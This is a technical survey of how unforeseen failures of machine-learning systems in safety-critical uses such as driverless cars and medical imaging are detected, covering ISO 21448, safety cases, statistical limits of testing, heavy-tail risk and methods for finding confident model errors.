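# Unforeseen failures of machine-learning systems in safety-critical use: detecting them, suspending approval and reopening the specification

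## What a safety approval covers and what an unforeseen failure is

In machine learning, a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A use is safety-critical when an error can injure or kill people. Safety-critical uses of machine learning include driverless taxis, emergency braking in ordinary cars and software that reads medical images. Before a company may sell or operate such a system, a public authority usually has to approve it, and the authority judges it against hazards and situations that someone thought of in advance. Some failures arise in situations that nobody responsible for the system had thought of. These failures raise the questions of how anyone finds out about them, when the authority should restrict or stop the system, and how much of the original design work engineers must redo.

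### What an approval certifies

"Approval" can refer to several legal acts. A permit allows a named company to run a service, such as driverless taxis, in a given place. A type approval allows every vehicle built to a given design to go on the road. A device authorisation lets a manufacturer sell a medical product for a stated purpose. In each case the authority accepts that the system is safe enough for a described use, but does not certify that it will never fail.

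Approval practice differs between the rail, aircraft and car industries, according to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from all three. In rail, an independent assessor examines a system and its safety case before approval and may attach conditions to its operation. In aviation, developers rate how severe the loss of each aircraft function would be, from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic", and the rating determines how rigorous development must be. Car equipment is not certified separately. The vehicle model must conform to national and international norms, and manufacturers follow the industry's own safety standards voluntarily.

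The same white paper lists the properties that the US Federal Aviation Administration had proposed by 2019 as sufficient for certification. One is that the implementation is correct "under foreseeable operating conditions". Approvals in general cover only foreseeable conditions, and three kinds of document define what counts as foreseeable.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, cites UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, as a good model, in which evidence and reasoning must support every safety claim. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the developers specified that the system should work, which for a driving system might be freeways, in daytime, in good weather. A scenario describes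 a situation and how it unfolds, such as a car following a lorry when a tree falls across the road 50 metres ahead. The National Academies describe a method that begins with a catalogue of scenarios meant to cover the whole domain, from right turns across a crosswalk to merging onto an expressway. They also concede that a car's surroundings are far less predictable than a warehouse robot's.

Together, the documents make the approval conditional. The safety case is an argument that risk is acceptable inside the ODD, given the listed scenarios. It does not cover a system that drives out of its ODD or encounters something the list omits while well inside it. The ODD boundary is also uncertain because, as the National Academies point out, the vehicle often has to judge weather and light with machine-learning components that make errors. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) adds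 that, besides an ODD, a vehicle needs an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event forces it out of the ODD at short notice.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

Traditional safety engineering looks for things that break. For cars, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) addresses malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems in ISO 26262. Another of its standards, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), addresses harm that a car can do while everything in it works as built. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway, although no part has failed. The system has a "functional insufficiency", meaning a gap in its specification or a limit in its performance, and a "triggering condition" in the scenario exposes it.

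The standard sorts scenarios by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether the developers know about them. The four resulting areas are known and safe, known and unsafe, unknown and unsafe, and unknown and safe. "Safe" here means "not hazardous".

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) describes what developers must do about the two unsafe areas. They must evaluate known hazardous scenarios explicitly and, where the risk is too high, change the function to reduce it. They can't do this for scenarios nobody has listed, so for the unknown unsafe area the standard requires them to show statistically that the remaining risk is low enough.

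The demonstration starts with an acceptance criterion, a statement of how much risk is tolerable. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through the standard's example of an automatic emergency brake. Needless braking can cause a collision from behind, so the brake must not do this more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The benchmark is the average distance between two such collisions, calculated from traffic statistics by dividing the total distance that all vehicles travel in a year by the number of rear-end collisions in that year. The developers then turn the criterion into a validation target, a test with a pass mark, such as a required distance of real driving.

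They also have to search for unknown hazardous scenarios. Recommended methods include long-term fleet tests, exploratory drives on real roads, and varying the details of scenarios systematically or at random. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake built with machine learning, treats any hazardous scenario found this way as a known one, so the ordinary duties for known scenarios apply to it.

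The search continues after release. Clause 13, which was not in the 2019 version of the standard, requires developers to define a field-monitoring process before release. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, on-board recording can capture scenarios in which the system made an emergency reaction or the driver unexpectedly took over. Developers may have to reconsider the risk evaluation if previously unidentified hazards appear or if assumptions about traffic rules or the environment change. Betschinske and colleagues write that monitoring can also be used to check whether the estimate of remaining risk made at release was accurate.

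The size of each area in the four-area picture represents the number of scenarios in it, not the risk they pose. A thousand rare, mild scenarios may matter less than a single common, lethal one. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review (SOTIF abbreviates the standard's title), found that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but gives no way to measure how many hazardous scenarios there are or how probable they are.

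So a developer who follows ISO 21448 concedes at release that unforeseen failures will probably occur, and claims only that they will add little risk. It follows that one unforeseen failure does not by itself refute the safety case. It does so if it reveals a situation too frequent or too severe to fit within the accepted remainder, or if it contradicts an assumption on which the argument depended. (The legal grounds for suspending an approval are another matter, and need not match this engineering test.)

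### Three meanings of "unknown"

Writers on the subject use "unknown" in at least three senses, and different kinds of detection work for each.

A model can make a confident error, in which it gives a wrong answer with high confidence and nothing in the output warns anyone. The National Academies mention an image classifier for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background as evidence for a bear. Such a classifier could well label a husky in a snowfield "bear" with near certainty, a mistake that any person looking at the picture would notice. To find errors like this, engineers need a source of truth outside the model, such as correctly labelled test images, a second sensor or a check on whether the output is physically plausible. Adjusting the confidence scores helps only in part. When a well-calibrated model gives answers at 99 per cent confidence, 99 in 100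 are right, but the wrong one still has the same score.

Other people could have predicted some failures that the developer did not foresee. ISO gives the example of an uncommon road sign that the specification omits, so the car cannot process it. Local drivers and the authority that put up the sign know what it means. Test drives in new places, complaints from the field or a second team can supply the missing knowledge. The National Academies suggest having several teams write the requirements independently and comparing the results, which would expose some omissions but not those that all the teams share.

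Other conditions are unknown to everyone. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes "previously unknown or even unknowable conditions" in environments that no one can fully specify. For example, a model trained to read chest X-rays before a new disease appeared has no category for it. No doctor had one then either, so no review before approval could have listed the disease. Such a condition can only be detected when an input looks unlike anything in the training data, or after it causes harm, through monitoring in service and incident investigation.

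Detecting unfamiliar inputs is itself unreliable. The National Academies explain that a neural network learns to represent the features its training task requires. If a new kind of object differs from familiar ones in a feature that never varied in the training data, the network may represent it just like a familiar object, and the novelty detector then raises no alarm. Engineers can test the detector on examples they held back from training, but the result applies after deployment only if future unfamiliar inputs resemble those examples, which nobody can check in advance.

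The three senses overlap, and the literature does not always distinguish them. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives inputs from outside the training distribution as its example of the "unsafe-unknown" area. But a developer may know that the training set contains no snow, in which case a snowy road is outside the training distribution without being unknown to the people responsible for the system. From here on, "unknown unknown" means a failure or hazardous situation that nobody responsible for the system had identified at approval, which covers the second and third senses. A confident error counts as one only if those people had also missed the situation that produced it.

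### Six levels of specification

Several layers of decisions connect a system's purpose to the trained model, each derived from the one above. Something can be left out at any layer. The table uses an emergency brake for pedestrians as its example.

| Level | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose and acceptable risk | What the system is for, and how much harm is tolerable | Prevent collisions; brake needlessly no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions |
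| 2. Hazards and safety goals | Which behaviour could cause harm, and what the system must avoid | Failing to brake for a person; braking for nothing |
| 3. ODD and scenarios | Where the system works, and what it will meet there | City streets by day; a child steps out between parked cars |
| 4. Required system behaviour | What the whole vehicle must do in each scenario | Stop, or slow down enough to avoid the collision |
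| 5. Requirements on the model and its data | What the learned component must achieve, and from which examples it learns | Detect people from a stated distance, even when partly hidden; images that cover such cases |
| 6. Trained model and test evidence | What the component does in fact | The network and its measured error rates |

Standards name and divide these levels differently. ISO 21448 covers the specification and design of the function in clause 5, then hazards and acceptable risk together in clause 6. Aviation developers define functions, then assess hazards, then write requirements. Organisations also use the word "specification" differently. ISO notes that many would not apply it to requirements derived during safety analysis, but an omission from those requirements still counts as an insufficiency of specification.

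### Why training data hide the gaps

In conventional software, engineers write each level down in words or code, and a reviewer can compare the documents. Machine learning breaks this sequence around level 5. According to the National Academies, the specification of a learned component is a set of training examples. It is always incomplete, since no one can collect every combination of camera image and laser scan, so safety depends on the model responding sensibly to inputs that fall between the examples. A kind of pedestrian missing from a million images is even harder to spot than a sentence missing from a requirements document.

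The specification a system learns from its data can differ from the written one. The National Academies describe medical imaging systems trained on data from a university hospital and then installed in one that treats, for instance, military veterans. Learning methods reach a low overall error rate partly by doing worse on rare cases, so the error rate rises when those cases become common. The software's stated purpose may be the same in both hospitals, even though its training data covered only the first.

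Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, states formally what the written part can still do. Nobody can list the correct output for every input, so developers write a contract: for every input i, if the assumptions A(i) hold, then the model's output must satisfy the guarantees G. For a pedestrian detector, G might say that within any run of N images the model finds each person in the critical range. Since no one can prove this for all inputs, the requirement becomes a probability:

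P(G holds | A holds) ≥ AC

AC is the acceptance criterion, and each input counts according to how often it occurs in the ODD. Burton admits that no one can know those frequencies exactly for a system as complex as a self-driving car. Engineers therefore use the share of failures in a test sample to estimate the failure rate.

This contract can fail to protect against an unforeseen situation in several ways. The situation may violate an assumption in A that nobody checks on the road. It may satisfy A but be missing from the test sample, so that the measured failure rate is lower than the true one. Or the guarantee may be wrong, so that the car hits someone even though the model satisfies the contract.

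Burton also offers a causal model of how such failures develop. The cause may be limited training data, an unsuitable model architecture, or what he calls ontological uncertainty, which means that the developers do not know enough about the inputs the system will meet. The cause leaves an insufficiency in the trained model, such as poor generalisation, which can lie dormant for a long time. When an input contains a triggering condition, the insufficiency produces a wrong output. Later processing steps may catch the error by comparing the output with radar data or by checking whether a pedestrian could have moved as fast as the output implies. If they don't, the system takes an unsafe action.

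The model is useful because it separates the failure people see from its cause. Witnesses and crash recorders capture the end of the chain. Suppose a car fails to brake for a person carrying a large sheet of plywood. The training set may have contained too few partly hidden people, although the requirements called for them (level 5). Or perhaps nobody had listed the scenario, so nobody asked for such images (level 3). Collecting more pictures of people with plywood would remove the symptom in both cases, but in the second the scenario list would still be incomplete, so choosing which level to revise is a separate problem.

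Burton's account takes the safety requirements as given. He calls it essential to argue that they contain no significant gaps and to show that the assumptions stay valid in operation, but he leaves both tasks aside. His chain is therefore most detailed for levels 5 and 6. For the levels above, Rueß and Burton use the term "semantic gap" to mean a discrepancy between the intended and specified functions. They trace it to unpredictable environments, to the complexity of the system itself, and to the transfer of decisions that once relied on human intuition or ethical judgement, which no one knows how to write down as a requirement.

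## What statistics can say about failures nobody has seen

Under ISO 21448, developers should show statistically that the remaining risk from hazards nobody has listed is low. The most direct way is to run the system, count the failures and estimate the failure rate from the count. Developers don't have to know beforehand what the failures will look like. But the method takes a very large amount of operation, and the estimate holds only while the system and its surroundings stay the same.

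### The limit from driving without a failure

Suppose a car has the same small probability p of a fatal crash in every mile, independently of every other mile. Its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is very close to e^(−pn). After n clean miles, a value of p that would have made such a record very unlikely is hard to believe. If "very unlikely" means a chance below 5 per cent, the highest value of p still worth believing solves e^(−pn) = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, so

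p ≈ 3/n

After a thousand trials without a failure, the strongest claim we can make at 95 per cent confidence is that the failure probability is below about 3 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, applied the calculation to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse, the fleet must drive

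n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Reported injuries are some 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million clean miles would be enough for those. And 275 million is a minimum, because it allows for no death at all. Anyone who wants to estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent has to wait for about 96 deaths, which at the human rate takes 8.8 billion miles.

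Distances on this scale are now achievable. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in the United States, reports more than 200 million real-world miles. But the calculation assumes that all the miles test one unchanging system. A University of York article on testing uses a German average of 3.85 million kilometres between collisions as its benchmark. Demonstrating that a system meets it takes 11.6 million collision-free kilometres, and engineers must restart the count if they change the function or its environment. Koopman (2025), a long-standing specialist in self-driving cars, raised the same objection to the RAND figure in a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He wrote that every software update, perhaps weekly, may invalidate the earlier experience, and that the human baseline varies widely and is hard to establish.

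### Failure rates too low to test

This problem arose in aviation decades earlier and in a worse form. The most often quoted figure for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. At 25 miles per hour, the death rate for human driving on American roads is about 270 per billion hours.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much a clean test record can say about a target like that. They began with an observer who has no prior opinion about the failure rate and has watched a program run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it runs a further t hours without failing is

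t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t = t₀, the probability is one half, so a thousand hours without failure give even odds of another thousand. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer must first watch a billion failure-free hours, which would take about 114,000 years with a single copy of the system. An observer with a strong prior opinion needs less testing, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on that opinion. In one of the paper's examples, the requirement is a median of a million hours to failure and the test lasts a thousand hours. The observer must more or less believe before the test that the system meets the requirement.

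In the same year, Butler and Finelli reached a similar result at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They assumed a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, which implies an average of 10 billion hours between failures. A single copy under test would take about 1.14 million years to fail once, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years to produce one failure.

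They also examined whether test-and-repair could shorten the wait. Engineers run a program until it fails, fix the bug and repeat, then fit a curve to the falling failure rate and extrapolate. For one experimental program, the curve reached the target only after 23 repairs, and finding the 23rd bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years. Even that estimate holds only if the trend from the first six bugs continues unchanged until the target is reached.

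Regulators have dealt with the gap by not requiring a demonstrated failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini quote aviation guidance that sets no numerical limit for software errors because no available method could establish one with enough confidence. British nuclear guidelines instead required designers to assume that safety-critical software fails at least once in 10,000 demands, however reliable it appears, so the plant also needs a separate safety mechanism. Road vehicles have a looser target and far larger fleets, so statistical evidence is more useful for them, within limits.

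### The probability of a type not yet seen

A plain failure count throws away useful information, namely whether each event was of a kind that reviewers had met before. The statistician I. J. Good published a way to use it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose reviewers have sorted N events into types, and N₁ of those types have occurred exactly once. The probability that the next event belongs to a type nobody has seen yet is then about

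N₁ / N

If a type of failure has probability p at each event, the chance that it is still missing after N events is (1 − p)^N, so it contributes p(1 − p)^N on average to the total probability of unseen types. The chance that it has appeared exactly once is Np(1 − p)^(N−1). Dividing this by N gives p(1 − p)^(N−1), which differs from the first expression only by a factor of 1 − p, and for a rare type that factor is almost 1. When both expressions are summed over all types, the totals are therefore nearly equal, so the number of types seen exactly once, divided by N, estimates the total probability of the types not yet in the catalogue. The estimate doesn't require knowing how many types exist or how rare each one is.

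Suppose a company has reviewed 5,000 recordings of moments when its cars braked hard or a remote operator stepped in, and 60 types of event appear only once. The estimated chance that the next recording shows a new type is 60/5,000, or 1.2 per cent, so a team that reviews a hundred recordings a day should expect about one new type a day.

The estimate partly fills the gap in ISO 21448 about how probable unlisted scenarios are. But the 1.2 per cent is a frequency and does not measure severity. It would be the same whether the new types were all oddly parked trailers or included a person lying in the road. Multiplying it by the average harm of the known types would assume, without justification, that unseen events are as mild as familiar ones.

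The formula also treats the events as independent draws from one unchanging population. If 40 of the recordings come from one flooded street on one night, they are closer to a single observation than to 40. A new city or a new season changes the population. The choice of trigger changes it too, because errors that caused neither hard braking nor a call for help were never recorded, and the estimate doesn't cover them. The estimate also depends on what reviewers count as a type. A team that files "cyclist at night" and "cyclist at night in rain" separately will have more one-time types, and a higher estimate, than a team that combines them.

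### When to stop collecting scenarios

Developers who test against a catalogue of scenarios need a rule for deciding when the catalogue is complete enough. Completeness also matters legally, because a proposed framework for type approval requires test scenarios to cover the operational design domain adequately (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024, *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*).

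Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treat the question of whether every type of driving scenario has been recorded as a coupon collector's problem, the puzzle of how many football stickers a child must buy to complete an album. They start from recorded driving sorted into scenario types, such as "lane change" or "cut-in", with the frequency of each. They add one hypothetical type that nobody has seen, give it a small probability, and scale down the other probabilities to keep the total at one. A computer then draws scenarios at random until every type has appeared, and runs this simulation many times. The result is the number of draws by which 95 per cent of the simulated collections were complete. Under this method, developers may stop collecting scenarios if they have recorded more than that number and found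 no new type.

With 15 known motorway types and a hypothetical one of probability 0.001, the simulation gave 2,991 scenarios. With 45 known types it gave 3,001. The rule of three, 3/p, gives 3,000, so the known types hardly matter as long as the hypothetical type is the rarest. The simulation and the rule differ when some known types are rarer still. For a city catalogue with types as rare as 1 in 10,000, the simulation gave about 46,000, because it also requires the rare known types to appear again. This is stricter than the question requires, since the developers already have those types on their list.

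In the paper's example, developers have 50,000 recorded motorway scenarios. That is enough to rule out, at 99 per cent confidence, an unseen type with a probability of 0.0001 or more, which requires 46,561 scenarios. Ruling out a type ten times rarer would require about 513,000. Three of the four frequency distributions in the experiments are invented, and Hauer and colleagues say the hypothetical probability is difficult to choose. They also warn that no amount of data from flat country will reveal what happens in mountains.

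The stopping rule can exclude any single missing type that occurs with at least a chosen frequency. It puts no upper limit on the number of rarer types or their combined risk.

### The heavy tail

According to Koopman, that combined risk is the central difficulty of driving on open roads. His *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argued that a "heavy tail" of rare surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving and fixing each failure as it appears. He returned to the argument in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026). Each rare event is so unlikely that it is probably missing from the training data, but there are so many of them that their joint risk is too large to ignore. Many involve only familiar objects. Every training set includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but a car must behave differently when a pedestrian is leaning on a fixed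 sign than when a road worker is holding a portable one.

Repairs do little to lower the failure rate when failures come from many rare hazards. Suppose there are 100,000 different hazards and a fleet meets each of them, on average, once in 10 billion miles. Together they produce one event every 100,000 miles. Over 10 million miles the fleet has about 100 events, nearly all from different hazards. If engineers repair every one perfectly, about 99,900 hazards remain and the rate falls by only 0.1 per cent. If they keep repairing each hazard as it appears, the expected share left after m miles is e^(−m/10,000,000,000). Less than a tenth of the hazards are removed after a billion miles, and halving the rate takes 6.9 billion miles.

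If the same starting rate came from ten hazards, each met once in a million miles, three million miles of driving and fixing would remove 95 per cent of them.

The two fleets have identical failure rates at the start, but the same failures soon recur in the ten-hazard fleet, while almost every failure in the other is the first of its kind. The ratio N₁/N, calculated on failures alone, would therefore give a regulator some idea of which situation a company is in, and whether fixing the cause of one failure would reduce the overall rate much.

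There is evidence of heavy tails in conventional software. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution. They also report that, in a command and control system, the total test time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure after the 40th failure, and 70 times after the 130th. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so each later repair takes more testing and improves reliability less. For driving, Koopman argues from examples and gives no measured distribution, so how heavy the tail is on real roads remains an open question.

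The arithmetic also assumes that each repair removes exactly one hazard, which may not be true of a learned system. Retraining on one flooded street may improve how a car handles floods in general, in which case the rate falls faster than in the example. But Koopman says that training aimed at a specific edge case sometimes fails to fix even that case. He suspects the cause is "end-to-end" learning, which makes sophisticated behaviour easier to get and bad behaviour harder to remove, though he calls this speculation.

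### What one serious harm proves

Suppose the target is at most one death per 100 million miles, and someone dies when a fleet has driven 20 million. A fleet that exactly meets the target expects 0.2 deaths over that distance. Its chance of having at least one is

1 − e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.18

which is the exponential formula that Butler and Finelli use for system failure. Nearly one in five fleets that meet the target would have had a death by then through bad luck. By rate alone, then, the death can't refute the target. At the usual 5 per cent level it would do so only if it came within the first 5 million miles or so. A second death in the 20 million would change the picture, since a fleet on target has less than a 2 per cent chance of two or more.

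The single death is still evidence. A fleet ten times worse than the target would have an 86 per cent chance of at least one death in 20 million miles, nearly five times the chance for the acceptable fleet. An assessor comparing the two should shift the odds towards the bad fleet by that factor. The shift may be decisive for an assessor who already had doubts, but not for one with good reasons for confidence.

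Good records can be overturned in a similar way. In the Center for Auto Safety interview *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, Koopman said that a company needs about 300 million miles without a death for 95 per cent confidence, and that a death the next day would invalidate that result. Yet even an acceptably safe fleet would probably have had a death within those 300 million miles. He expects the question to stay open until about a billion miles.

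Finding the cause of the death can settle the question much sooner. Investigators might find that the car doesn't recognise people pushing a certain kind of handcart. If fleet recordings show that a car encounters such a person in its path once per 5 million miles, and in simulation it fails to brake in half the cases, the defect will cause a death every 10 million miles, assuming each failure kills. That is ten times the target rate for all causes combined. Although the fleet has had only one death so far, which is compatible with that rate, the safety case's claim about pedestrians no longer holds. Engineers can establish this by measuring how often the triggering situation occurs, which takes far fewer miles than counting deaths. Monitoring schemes set thresholds on near misses and other precursors because these are also more frequent than deaths.

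### Counting earlier knowledge, and keeping it after an update

An assessor usually knows something about a system from its design and laboratory tests before road testing begins. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge, but Littlewood and Strigini's example shows the danger of letting a strong prior opinion alone determine the conclusion. Strigini, Zhao, Bishop and others developed conservative Bayesian inference to limit this danger. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) presented a variant for driverless cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*.

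In ordinary Bayesian inference, the assessor must supply a complete probability distribution for the failure rate, which nobody can really justify. In the conservative version, the assessor states only one or two defensible beliefs. Many distributions fit those beliefs, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable answer.

Take an assessor who is 90 per cent confident that the death rate is no higher than one per billion miles, and who wants to support the weaker claim of no more than one per 100 million. The least favourable distribution puts the 90 per cent at exactly one per billion. It puts the other 10 per cent just above one per 100 million, where a fleet that misses the target is hardest to tell from one that meets it. After n miles without a death, the confidence in the claim is

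C = 0.9e^(−n/1,000,000,000) / [0.9e^(−n/1,000,000,000) + 0.1e^(−n/100,000,000)]

An assessor who starts 90 per cent confident reaches 95 per cent after about 83 million miles, compared with 300 million under the rule of three. Starting at 50 per cent, the assessor needs about 327 million miles, so the prior knowledge does not reduce the distance required. The benefit therefore depends on whether the initial 90 per cent was justified, which an unforeseen failure gives good reason to question.

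Earlier versions of the method worked only for failure-free records. Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended it to records with a few failures, so an assessor can keep using it after a crash. They also cautioned against taking a falling rate of disengagements, the moments when a safety driver takes over, as proof of safety; an extrapolated trend is useful only for planning tests.

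Records must be detailed enough to show what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a component that decides whether to let a car's planned movement go ahead or to intervene. A log may record that the component failed four times without showing whether it intervened needlessly or missed a danger. They found that such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. They also describe "confidence bootstrapping", a scheme by Bishop and colleagues in which a company starts with a small deployment and expands it as accumulated safe operation supports predictions of safe operation over longer periods.

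All this assumes that the system stays the same, but the software in driverless cars changes. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict position that tests support a reliability claim only for the software version tested, and that each version needs some road testing of its own. But discarding all the earlier evidence after a small change seems wasteful. Several papers since 2020 have sought a compromise. The assessor states how confident they are that the changed system is no worse than the old one, and that confidence determines how much of the old evidence carries over.

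The most recent paper, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), gives an invented example of a car that drives through autumn and winter, then continues in the same city in spring and summer. Adverse scenarios make up 14 per cent of driving in autumn and winter and 9 per cent in spring and summer, so the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the risk per scenario has not risen. In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. When added to 200 failure-free summer scenarios, they raise confidence in the safety claim from 84.4 to 89.9 per cent. More winter driving adds little after that, because the remaining doubt about whether summer is riskier limits how far winter evidence can support the claim.

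That ratio of about eight to one applies to a change of weather with the software unchanged. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Earlier papers covered replaced or improved systems, but they assumed that the new system was probably better. That assumption is weakest for a repair made in a hurry after an accident. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that the harm a bad fix can do has no upper limit. The only way they saw to become confident that a fix had introduced no new fault was to run the repaired software for a long time without seeing such a fault cause a failure.

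## Experiments on finding errors a model does not flag

Every estimate of a failure rate relies on a count of the failures someone has noticed, and confident errors often go unnoticed. Some researchers search for these errors before or between releases, with help from people who know the right answers. Others build runtime monitors, which have to flag doubtful inputs or outputs while the system is working and nobody can supply the right answer. Much of this literature calls any confident error an "unknown unknown".

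### Paying people to beat the model

In *Beat the Machine* (2011), an early experiment, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost studied software that kept advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Fewer than one page in a thousand contained any. If the software correctly classifies 95 per cent of hateful pages and 95 per cent of harmless ones, a reviewer who checks pages at random must read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that the software passed as harmless, and will come across about 1,000 wrongly blocked pages on the way. Reviewers usually save effort by checking the cases where the model is least certain, which finds more errors but misses those the model makes with high confidence.

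The researchers instead paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to submit pages that the model would get wrong. At first, workers earned one cent for every five web addresses, plus up to 50 cents for each page the model misclassified. They could not tell how well they were doing, because other people had to judge the pages first, which took minutes to hours. The researchers then showed workers the model's classification immediately. Workers responded by submitting harmless pages that the model blocked, which were easier to find, and some cheated by submitting random pages and claiming that the model was wrong. So the researchers split the job into separate tasks, one of which asked only for hateful pages that the model had passed. They also made the bonus proportional to the model's confidence in its wrong answer.

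With this design, the hate-speech model misclassified 27 per cent of the pages that workers submitted, compared with 9 per cent of a random sample spread evenly over the range of confidence scores. For a second model, which detected adult content, the figures were just over 25 per cent and 16 per cent. In about a quarter of the errors that workers found, the model had classified the page as harmless with 100 per cent confidence. Most errors in the random sample were close to the boundary between the two classes.

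These percentages don't measure the effort each method took. Workers saw the model's verdict before they submitted a page, so they could discard pages it got right, and the 27 per cent is a share of the pages they submitted, not of the pages they examined. In a more informative test, the researchers trained a new model on the workers' errors to separate wrongly passed pages from wrongly blocked ones. It did this well on pages held back from training, which would be hard to explain if the errors had no patterns in common. A model trained on the workers' errors was of little use on the errors from the random sample, and vice versa, so the two methods had found different weaknesses.

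When errors cluster, one batch of new training data might remove many of them. But Attenberg and colleagues did not settle how to use the errors in retraining, and they warned that giving extra weight to a model's biggest mistakes can damage what it learns.

### Choosing which recordings to check

A car maker cannot reasonably pay the public to stage dangerous situations, but it has a large store of recordings whose correct labels nobody has checked. Reviewers have time to check only some of them. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) devised a procedure for choosing which ones to review. It needs only the model's answers and confidence scores, so an outsider can apply it without access to the model's workings or training data.

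The reviewers choose a class in which false positives would have serious consequences, and collect every input that the model assigned to it with a confidence above 0.65. An algorithm then sorts these inputs into groups, each with a short description, such as the presence of one word in a text and the absence of another. The algorithm favours groups whose members resemble one another and received similar confidence scores, because the model probably treated them alike and, if it was wrong about one, may well be wrong about the rest.

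The second stage decides which group to check next. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide a limited number of coins between trying new machines and playing the best one so far. The procedure checks one input from every group. After that it always picks the group with the highest value of

ū + √(2 ln N / n)

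Here ū is the average reward from the group so far, n is the number of checks made in it, and N is the number of checks made in all groups. The reward is 1 for each error found, minus a small penalty for the reviewer's time. A group can score highly because reviewers have found many errors in it or because they have checked few of its inputs. Checked inputs do not go back into the group, so the errors left in it change as reviewers work through it. To allow for this, the procedure gives older results less weight in ū, n and N.

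The researchers tried the procedure on four datasets, with enough reviewing time to check a fifth of the collected inputs. For one test they trained a model on pictures of black dogs and of cats of any colour except black. Colour separated the two perfectly in training, so the model could call a white dog a cat with high confidence. The procedure used many of its checks on a group of white chihuahuas and a group of brown dogs, and few on a group of white cats, which the model mostly classified correctly.

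The new procedure also collected more reward than checking at random, checking the least confident answers first, or checking the inputs that differed most from the training data. The last method required access to the training data, which the new procedure did not have. In this test, the errors that reviewers had already found nearby were a better guide to further errors than how much an input differed from the training data.

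The procedure assumes that errors cluster and that the recorded features can distinguish the clusters. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that if the features can't do this, no algorithm will do better than blind search. In three of the four datasets, they created the clusters themselves by removing whole groups from the training data. In the fourth, which was closer to ordinary use, they trained a model on electronics reviews and tested it on book reviews. On that dataset, a standard bandit algorithm did slightly better than theirs at choosing between the groups.

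The search is also limited to what the fleet has recorded. If no car has filmed a person carrying a sheet of plywood, no method of choosing recordings will find one. *Beat the Machine* did not have this problem, because its workers could search the whole web. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines the two approaches. An algorithm learns readable rules that approximate how the model reaches its confident answers. Workers then look for an example that fits a given rule but that the model gets wrong.

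### Searching for subgroups that fail

When a company has a large test set with correct labels, a program can search for subgroups on which the model fails without anyone suggesting where to look. In the simplest version, engineers record attributes of each image, such as the weather, the time of day and the distance to the nearest person, and the program compares error rates across combinations of attributes. Six attributes with five values each give 15,625 combinations. Even if the model were equally accurate on all of them, a test at the usual 5 per cent level would single out about 780 by chance. A stricter test removes most of these false positives but needs more images in each subgroup, and many subgroups have few images. By the rule of three, 30 images without an error show only that the error rate is below about 10 per cent.

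*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses Good and Turing's estimate of unseen types to estimate how much of a system's operation falls in states that the data barely cover. In tests on wearable sensors that recognise what the wearer is doing, this share could grow sharply as the definitions of the states became more realistic. Data on hospital admissions also showed poor coverage. Developers can use the measure to see when a good average error rate is weak evidence of how a system performs in some conditions.

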